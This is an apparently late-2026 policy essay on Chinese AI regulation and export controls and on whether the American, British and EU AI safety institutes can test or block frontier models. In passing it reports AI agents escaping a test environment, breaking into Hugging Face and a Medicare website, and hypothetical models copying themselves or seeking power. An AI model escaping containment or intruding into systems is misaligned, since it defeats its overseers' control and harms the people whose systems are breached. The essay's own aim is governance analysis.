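AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and the authorities stopped Chinese media from broadcasting the match live. Two months later China's cabinet published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor, called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" in *AI Superpowers* (2018).

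China was already moving toward its 2017 plan before Lee's defeat. In July 2015 the cabinet named AI as one of eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering began a study of AI strategy that year. Four ministries and agencies issued a three-year AI action plan in May 2016, so soon after Lee's defeat that they had probably drafted much of it beforehand. Ke's match came too late to shape the 2017 plan much. That plan does not mention Go, and it cites other countries' AI strategies as a reason for action.

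Lee's defeat may still have made the plan more ambitious and sped it up. Two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times in 2017 that the match had a profound effect on Chinese politicians. Only the added ambition and speed would count as reactive policy.

A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment attributes the 2017 plan mainly to economic strategy. Leaders wanted new sources of growth, and they had seen state support work for 5G networks. The plan also steered existing government venture funds towards AI. China's share of global investment in AI startups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, but the plan cannot explain the whole increase, because it was published midway through 2017.

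### Chips and chatbots

The American chip controls of October 2022 had a modest effect at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied. But nobody knew that in late 2022, and the controls looked like a possible threat to the survival of Chinese AI.

Here too the government expanded an existing program, its national chip investment funds. The first, set up in 2014, had about 139 billion yuan, and the second, in 2019, had about 204 billion. The third, set up in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined.

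ChatGPT arrived less than two months after the controls and showed that China had fallen behind despite years of investment. The first official response was a strict set of draft rules for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published in April 2023. The draft required training data and answers to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could meet. Scholars published proposals to soften it, and the search company Baidu quietly lobbied for softer rules too.

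The final version, in July, asked developers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted systems they did not offer to the public. Its second signatory was the state economic planner, the National Development and Reform Commission, suggesting that the regulators now included an advocate for growth. The government also put off a comprehensive AI law. The title of an analysis by Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar, summed up the argument for looser rules by calling a failure to develop the greatest threat to security.

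ChatGPT led to binding rules on Chinese developers, while neither R1 nor Kimi K3 led to binding rules on American ones. But the Chinese rules mostly covered what chatbots say. ChatGPT influenced their timing and then helped the people who wanted them weaker.

### Control and growth

The Carnegie paper presents this history as a cycle. Chinese leaders use technology to create growth and regulate lightly when they think the country is behind, then reassert control when they feel strong.

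| Period | Economy | Perceived technical position | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth around 6.5% a year | Catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Rebound to 8.4% growth in 2021 | Level with the United States or ahead in some fields | Large fines, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | 3.1% growth in 2022, high youth unemployment | Behind, after ChatGPT | Softer rules, AI law delayed |
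| From early 2025 | Weak | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 | Rapid adoption, with signs of tighter control |

The evidence comes from four periods chosen by people who already knew what had happened in them. Other things changed between periods. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 coincided with Xi Jinping's campaign against inequality and the Communist Party's hundredth anniversary, and it hit private tutoring companies as well as technology firms. The economic half of the theory also fits the first period poorly, because growth was healthy and regulation was light. China's perceived technical position seems the better predictor.

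The theory did not predict 2026 very well, though. Mythos was evidence that China was behind again, which should have led to looser rules, but the government tightened them. One could reply that Kimi K3 and other Chinese models kept officials confident, but then the theory can explain either looser or tighter rules.

In 2026, China pushed AI hard at home while restricting its export, which shows that a government can pursue control and growth together. The government's digital plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to raise adoption of AI agents and new smart devices from 40% to more than 90%, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* (2026). The plan also promises specific rules for agents.

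### Fear of Mythos

Chinese officials were publicly silent after the Mythos announcement, but privately they were worried. AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters report, cites two people who said the authorities deeply feared that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials also resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use the model even for ordinary work.

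The fear was reasonable. In April, analysts at the consulting firm IDC pointed out, in a commentary that ChinaTalk translated, that Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals depend on the kind of open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Unlike Anthropic's partners, Chinese companies had to find the flaws themselves or wait for a public fix.

Over about a month in June and July, the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including ones not yet released. Officials also talked about treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund startups. According to Reuters' sources, the limits might apply only to future models and might never come into force.

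Xi then spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". He also encouraged open-source development and objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far. The Carnegie paper had already listed technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response among China's safety plans in 2025, before Mythos, so Xi was restating existing policy at a higher political level.

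In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, finally named Mythos in public, calling it a danger to critical infrastructure in the CAC's journal. Many of his readers there were presumably officials. The Commerce Ministry had already been working on restrictions for months, so the people who needed convincing that Mythos was a threat were probably inside the government.

### What China had decided by December

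On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology issued Announcement 48, which proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17. These controls were still a draft in November, according to two law firms' accounts, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Only a registration requirement took effect at once. Until the final list comes into force, a company must register with the Commerce Ministry before it sells or licenses any of the 40 technologies abroad.

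The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

The first condition has no effect yet. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, met the second condition, but a developer could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model. The third could cover almost any popular model, because rankings disagree and the draft does not specify which rankings count.

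These controls would not cover use through a website, an app or a paid connection, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). This makes some sense for safety, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker. But technology that is already public is also exempt, and the ministry promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Depending on how officials apply these rules, a company might still be able to publish the weights of a dangerous model with little delay.

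| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Policy on AI agents (May) | Issued |
| Rules on AI companions (July) | In force |
| Registration of AI technology exports (October) | In force, temporarily |
| Export bans and licences for 23 AI technologies | Draft, with comments due by 15 November |
| Mandatory safety standard for AI agents | Officials are drafting it |
| Comprehensive AI law | Promised |
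| Penalties for leaks, limits on startup funding | Discussed, according to Reuters' sources |
| Sanctions on American AI companies | An option if Washington acts first, according to Bloomberg's sources |

On 3 November a senior official at the National Development and Reform Commission said the commission would speed up work on a national AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still has no national law specifically on AI. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, the official also said developers would have to disclose safety incidents and software flaws, though companies would get a transition period.

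Some developers changed their models without waiting for the final rules. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive hacking skills after the draft appeared. The draft is unlikely to have caused all of these changes, because Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only a week later, and Z.ai had carried out security reviews of its GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights in August. The talks that began in June and fear of American sanctions over distillation may have mattered more.

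### Who could oversee a frontier model?

The CAC has the most experience of regulating AI companies. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must register it with the CAC if it could influence public opinion. Under a February 2024 technical standard, the company must first write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. The standard covers political content, discrimination and privacy, among other things. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

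China's registration system can delay products, as it did in 2023, when Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months until the rules were ready. Yet Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) says that none of China's mechanisms gives regulators a standard way to block a model before release. Registration applies to public services in China, but a developer can post a model's weights for anyone to download without registering. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* observes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 without any visible official scrutiny, and that the government does not seem to check new models for hacking or biological abilities. Companies talk to regulators informally, so officials may know more than outsiders can see.

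Authority is also spread across many ministries. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes a critical lack of specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models. Other bodies are building some of this capacity. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a state-backed testing institution has extended its benchmark to frontier risks, and that the main standards body has a new working group on AI safety. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities also began building a safety benchmark for large models in July.

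The nearest counterpart to a foreign safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Other countries had formed a network of safety institutes without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the association as a bid for a seat at the table. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its creation a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China. But Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* found no secretariat or executive body behind the name, only a loose network of research institutions. In 2025 companies renewed a set of voluntary safety commitments under its umbrella. DeepSeek was absent, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About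 AI Safety?*

| Durability test | CAC and its chatbot registration | Export registration | AI Safety and Development Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | National laws and binding rules | A ministerial announcement | None of its own |
| Money | State budget | Commerce Ministry's budget | No known budget |
| Independence | From companies, but not from the party | Run by a ministry that also promotes trade | Members include institutions that build AI |
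| Influence | Has delayed products, over content | Too new to judge | No known decision that it changed |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) will almost certainly last, because the party will always have a reason to keep it for censorship, much as airlines and passengers have a reason to keep the FAA. It is less certain that the CAC will ever seriously examine other dangers. Even with a secure budget, it could go on testing only for political content.

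Limited computing power may be another obstacle. People Asia Society interviewed in Shanghai argued that American chip controls leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. These interviewees have an interest in ending the controls, but the effect is plausible. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) suggests that the laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and seldom as a research priority.

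### Safety, politics or competition?

Some of the official concern about safety predates Mythos, which makes it more credible. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this concern to a September 2024 framework, prepared under the CAC's guidance, which said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The May 2026 policy on agents tells developers to improve at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. In September a senior CAC official warned about models that escape from test environments. By then Kimi K3 had escaped from one during a British test, and OpenAI's agents had done something more serious.

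The case that political control is the aim rests on the fact that the rules the government has enforced longest are about content. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen Yixin put political and ideological security first in his list of six dangers of AI. The October draft also covers technology for detecting deepfakes and for processing minority languages, neither of which has much to do with losing control of a frontier model.

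Competition with Washington explains other parts of the draft better. A top-ten ranking measures success more than danger, and the same announcement covers solar panels. The Commerce Ministry called the revision routine and said it was aimed at no country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), but it also said it wanted to keep AI under human control and prevent attacks on infrastructure. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms to the same list in 2020, when the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok. On 30 November, the ministry announced controls on advanced humanoid robots, months after a similar American move. Unlike the AI proposal, these controls are final, and they take effect on 29 December, according to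 The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026).

Chinese officials may not see these as separate motives. Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security. But the motives would lead to different policies at home. A government worried mainly about rivals would restrict exports, while one worried about the models themselves would also want to test them before anyone in China could download them.

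In July, ChinaTalk's staff guessed what Beijing would do when a Chinese model matched Mythos. Their guesses ranged from an open release with no intervention to a secret model that only the state could use, but most thought the most likely outcome was a period of early access for ministries and trusted companies. An approximate test came, perhaps sooner than they expected. An American developer judged an open-weight Zhipu model, presumably GLM-5.3, about as good as Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. Zhipu first warned organisations about flaws in their systems, then let anyone download the model, in China or abroad.

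## Have the AI safety institutes lasted, and what would secure them?

Like China, the United States and Britain lack a body that can both test a frontier model and stop its release. The American and British institutes that test these models have each lasted three years, but neither can order a company to do anything. The European Union's AI Office has a stronger legal position, though its most important powers date only from August 2026.

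| Test of durability | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Survives under its third name | Survives under its second name | Survives |
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute of its own | The EU's AI Act |
| Money | $10 million a year, plus a loan | About £66 million a year, with more promised | The European Commission's budget |
| Independence | Belongs to the Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | Answers to ministers who also promote AI | Belongs to the Commission, which also promotes AI |
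| Influence | Marginal in the largest decision of 2026 | Companies fix flaws it finds | Too early to judge |

### CAISI

The Biden administration announced CAISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that sets technical standards. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, the institute continued under NIST's general powers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it that June, complaining that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match Trump's new term for AI.

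Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people who said CAISI kept testing models throughout. By Lewis's measure, a new name alone does not end an agency, so CAISI has survived.

It has done so on very little money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives its 2026 funding as $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the total to about $15 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight* puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, which is roughly $87 million. That is between eight and nine times CAISI's regular funding, but slightly less than six times the total with the loan. Published comparisons of the two institutes disagree because only some of them include the loan.

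CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns after realising where he used to work. Burns could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic. The concern about his past employer was reasonable, but most people with the right skills have worked for one of the companies CAISI tests. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

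In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that some officials thought Trump's June executive order had assigned a new group to do work that CAISI already did. The joint report on Kimi K3 still came out in July, so the administration evidently made an exception for a Chinese model.

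The June order to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is the best evidence of how little influence CAISI has. The Commerce Department issued the order. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent and Wiles. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while Fall held technical meetings with the company. CAISI's tests may have informed some of these people, but nobody had a legal duty to consider the results, and there is no sign that they changed any decision.

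CAISI's staff may now be getting closer to the people who make decisions. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House will alter or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the arrangement could bring CAISI more prominence and money. The history of the New Deal bodies gives the optimists some support, since independence made young agencies more likely to end. But a testing body's warnings are worth much less if people suspect the president's staff has edited them.

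### UK AISI

Britain also launched its institute in November 2023 without a statute, and it has fared much better. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has about 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. Transformer reports that the institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

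UK AISI's influence over companies depends on their willingness to give it access to their models. A developer gives UK AISI a model, usually before release, and the testers look for dangerous abilities and for ways around the safeguards. They tell the developer what they found, and the developer tries to fix the problems and reports back. In return, the companies get expert testing that they would otherwise have to arrange themselves. The documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and those Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have reported some privately.

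UK AISI also has close ties within the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has advised the prime minister on AI, and its staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which can pass warnings to banks or hospitals. These ties give it no legal powers. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, praised its research but promised no new powers, and said existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it, according to the UK Parliament record.

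The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a month after the DeepSeek panic and four months before the American institute also dropped "Safety" from its name. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name better reflected what the team had always done, and that its work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech. His account was incomplete, because the institute's founding plan had included AI's effects on society. The institute itself later wrote of "a clearer, more focused remit".

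Kyle also announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and closer work with defence laboratories. The change narrowed the institute's focus and moved it nearer to the security agencies, but the institute kept the work most relevant to frontier models, which covers biological weapons, hacking and the possibility that a model might itself become dangerous. The change may even have protected that work, since few politicians want to cut work labelled as security.

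### When the White House closed the door

A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. Later that month Politico reported that the White House's cyber office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that, according to a US official, the White House wanted to make American systems secure first.

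ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes a letter in which UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told members of Parliament that the institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that by 12 October the institute was testing American frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The interruption was short, but Britain had no right to the models and could only ask for access to be restored. A statute would help in dealing with companies that do business in Britain, but it would not bind the White House.

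British ministers have not proposed an AI law but have left the option open. The government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill (Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026*, 2026). In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider binding rules if voluntary testing stopped working, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. By September the government had rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous models (Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the summer's debate). In October Narayan promised to look at incident reporting in a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, replied that there was no new power, no timetable and no duty on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

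Funding has been easier to secure than legislation. On 24 October the government announced another £120 million for UK AISI, nearly two years' worth of its current budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that two days earlier, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found serious flaws in the programming language PHP. The shutdowns came too late to have prompted the funding, but the summer's hacking incidents probably helped. The government's budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

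A body that depends on goodwill also has little obligation to explain itself. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had waited almost two months for UK AISI to confirm a meeting.

### The European AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in early 2024. The AI Act, which the EU adopted that year, makes the office responsible for supervising general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and restrict a model or recall it from the European market. Its power to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

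Only new EU legislation, agreed by both the European Parliament and the member governments, could take these powers away. This protects the rules better than a British or American minister's decision could, but it protects the office's independence much less, because the office is part of a Commission department that also promotes European AI. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar conflict.

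In July 2026 the EU postponed the part of the AI Act that deals with "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. Perez notes that people must be able to interrupt such a system with a "stop" button or something similar. Most of the duties were to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, the National Law Review reported in July. The main duties for frontier models stayed in place.

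Competition with the United States and China made the delay easier to justify. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that Europe was falling behind both and that heavy regulation was one reason. In July 2025 more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A month later Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. That threat is an example of pressure from a partner more than fear of a rival.

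But the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, five months before Mythos appeared, so it was not reacting to the model. R1 may have strengthened the argument, though Draghi had made it four months before R1. Another reason was practical, as companies needed detailed technical standards to know how to comply, and the organisations writing them were late. The Commission at first wanted the duties to start when the standards were ready, and no later than the dates now in the law, which is good evidence that the missing standards mattered.

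Late standards cannot fully explain the delay, however. The Commission refused to pause the deadlines in July 2025, even though everyone knew by then that the standards were late. Political pressure grew over the next four months and was probably decisive. Competition therefore explains part of the delay, but through steady worry about Europe's economy rather than alarm at one model.

### California, New York and preemption

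Several American states have passed binding rules for frontier developers, while Congress has not. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in September 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A year later he signed a milder one, S.B. 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and imposes the most duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. California's legislators began working on the subject in early 2024, before R1's release, and continued after it.

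New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The act follows much of California's approach but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office for frontier AI inside the state's financial regulator. Illinois lawmakers went further in 2026 with S.B. 315, the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

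These laws make companies disclose more, but Perez finds that state AI statutes do not give officials the power to stop a running system. A company that learns to train capable models with less computing power could also fall below the California law's size threshold.

Technology companies and the Trump administration want Congress to override (preempt) state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state's statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years while requiring federal transparency reports and audits.

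There is a good argument for a single national rule, since a model is the same in New York as in California and few people are qualified to examine it. But preemption would replace state laws that already bind companies with federal rules that an unsympathetic administration might barely enforce. To address this, the draft would end its suspension of state laws after three years unless Congress renewed it, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* explains. Expiry dates usually help opponents of regulation, but this one would bring the state laws back if Congress delayed its vote. Most House Democrats still thought the suspension too broad, which all but ended the draft's chances before the midterm elections.

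### Writing CAISI into law

Obernolte had more success with a smaller bill. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would write CAISI's current tasks into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte told the committee in July that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that it could use more. Kratsios said the difficulty was hiring testers who could easily earn more at a company, and suggested that experts could come for limited "tours of duty". Transformer reports that a budget ceiling kept the committee from going above $20 million. The bill would only authorise the money, and Congress would still have to provide it each year in a separate bill.

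Judging by Lewis's figures, a statute would probably help CAISI survive, but CAISI's larger problem is that people ignore it. The Office of Technology Assessment had a statute when it lost its funding, and the scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb had one when Truman overruled them. A law that describes what CAISI already does might keep it in its present weak position for decades.

Congress could add duties that make CAISI harder to ignore. The energy secretary, for example, has to say publicly whether he accepts recommendations from the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons plants. Under a similar rule, the Commerce secretary could reject a CAISI finding but would have to give his reasons. Congress could also require CAISI to publish its results, except for details that would help an attacker. That requirement would have made the halt in publication illegal.

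### Which department?

The same bill orders a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, either to another office in the Commerce Department or to a separate agency within the department. Some members of the House Science Committee have talked about moving it out of Commerce altogether, because the department's main purpose is economic growth. They discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets; the Department of State, which has experience negotiating with other governments; or the Department of War, which has expertise in military uses.

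A security department might protect CAISI from commercial pressure but hide its work from the public. Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to put oversight under civilian control, said that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The other departments aren't neutral either, because each has its own uses for powerful models.

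Moving also takes time, and a new agency would begin with few allies. In the 1950s, worry about recruitment helped prevent the breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission. That worry is stronger for CAISI, which is much smaller. It employs some of the best technical people in the government, including Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, and they could leave during a long reorganisation. A separate agency within the Commerce Department seems the safest first step, provided it controls its own publications.

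### Who checks the auditors?

Outside auditors could make up for the government's shortage of staff. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license organisations to examine frontier models and would require every large developer to hire one. A developer could still ignore its auditor's recommendations, but it could not pick a firm that CAISI considered incompetent. That is an improvement on the White House Accord, under which each company chooses its own auditor and the auditor needs no licence.

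AI companies pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors an incentive to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that soon failed. An AI auditor that delays a profitable model may not get next year's contract. The Associated Press also points out that developers can limit what evaluators see and stop using them. A regulator could assign auditors at random and receive their reports directly, while the company still pays. This would remove most of the incentive to be lenient, though the regulator would need enough expertise to recognise a bad report.

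Auditing could also weaken the government's own testing. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role government testing would have if the largest companies set up their own evaluations or hired outside firms. One possible answer is for CAISI to keep testing for abilities that depend on secret knowledge, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons, and spot-check the auditors' work on the rest.

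### The power to block a release

Sacks objected to the June 2026 restrictions, arguing that the United States had chosen to win the AI race through innovation and departed from that strategy "at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes the dispute). A short, predictable review answers part of this objection, as the calculation for a six-month lead showed. The more serious problem is whether whoever holds the power can be trusted. An official who can stop a dangerous model can also punish a company the president dislikes, and large developers may be able to use complicated rules against smaller competitors. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, require that any new measure not create a regulator that is likely to misuse its powers.

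A statute could limit that danger by listing the grounds for an order, requiring written evidence and allowing a quick appeal to a court. Officials have shown that they will use export controls if there is no such statute, with none of these protections. This strengthens the case for a blocking law, because the government would still have power over releases without one.

A power over releases would still not have covered the worst incidents of 2026, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare website were in testing or internal use. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. The main gap was mostly legal authority to intervene when the harm was to people's finances or reputations, for example, and mostly technical ability when AI agents were involved. Two language models classified the incidents, so the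 exact figures deserve some caution. Perez proposes requiring companies to keep a working means of stopping an agent at every point where it can be halted, and allowing officials to order an interruption through the infrastructure it runs on.

### Deciding before the next crisis

Officials could also agree in advance how to respond if a model reaches a certain level of danger. Fist and colleagues want the government to define when AI that automates AI research becomes a severe risk. A company that crossed one of these thresholds would have an incentive to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. A threshold set in advance is harder to dismiss as panic, and it leaves officials less room to change their minds because a rival has just released a new model.

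*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) suggests a public registry where companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger that response and what resources they would commit. Officials could then spot mismatched plans before a crisis. For example, a developer might expect a cloud company to shut down a runaway model, while the cloud company planned to wait for a court order. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act.

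The weak point is setting the threshold. One that is too low produces false alarms until people stop believing it, and one that is too high is reached only after the damage is done. The technology changes so quickly that a good threshold may be out of date in a year. Mengesha cites experiments, modelled on climate negotiations, in which people stopped cooperating when they did not know exactly where disaster began. Companies also dislike giving up their freedom to decide, particularly if competitors keep theirs.

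*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* avoids part of this problem by asking what a government must be able to do, whatever happens. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners had not prepared for a virus that, like COVID-19, people without symptoms could spread. The British security risk assessment also leaves out new risks more than two years away. A planner using the paper's method might imagine that an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. Without estimating how likely this is, she can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let that agency shut the computers down.

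The researchers tried the method on four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and hacking. They chose varied scenarios, including both accidents and intended harm, and judged which government abilities would help in each. Bringing institutions together quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most methods. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities were indispensable, so a government that lacked any one of them would fail. For biological attacks and hacking, existing agencies could supply more of the abilities needed.

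These results are very preliminary. The researchers did the rating themselves, covered only 13 of 65 abilities, and rated none of them more than twice. A list of everything that might be useful will also exceed any budget, and deciding what to buy first brings back the question of which danger is most likely, so governments probably need some forecasting too. But the exercise is cheap, and OpenAI's break-in to the Medicare website went unnoticed for eight weeks, which suggests that "who would notice?" is a good first question.

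### The Congress of 2027

Supporters of any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will then take over with at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *The Congress that could decide AI*. Zoe Lofgren, who said she would have supported $100 million for CAISI, is likely to lead the House Science Committee, as FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) reports.

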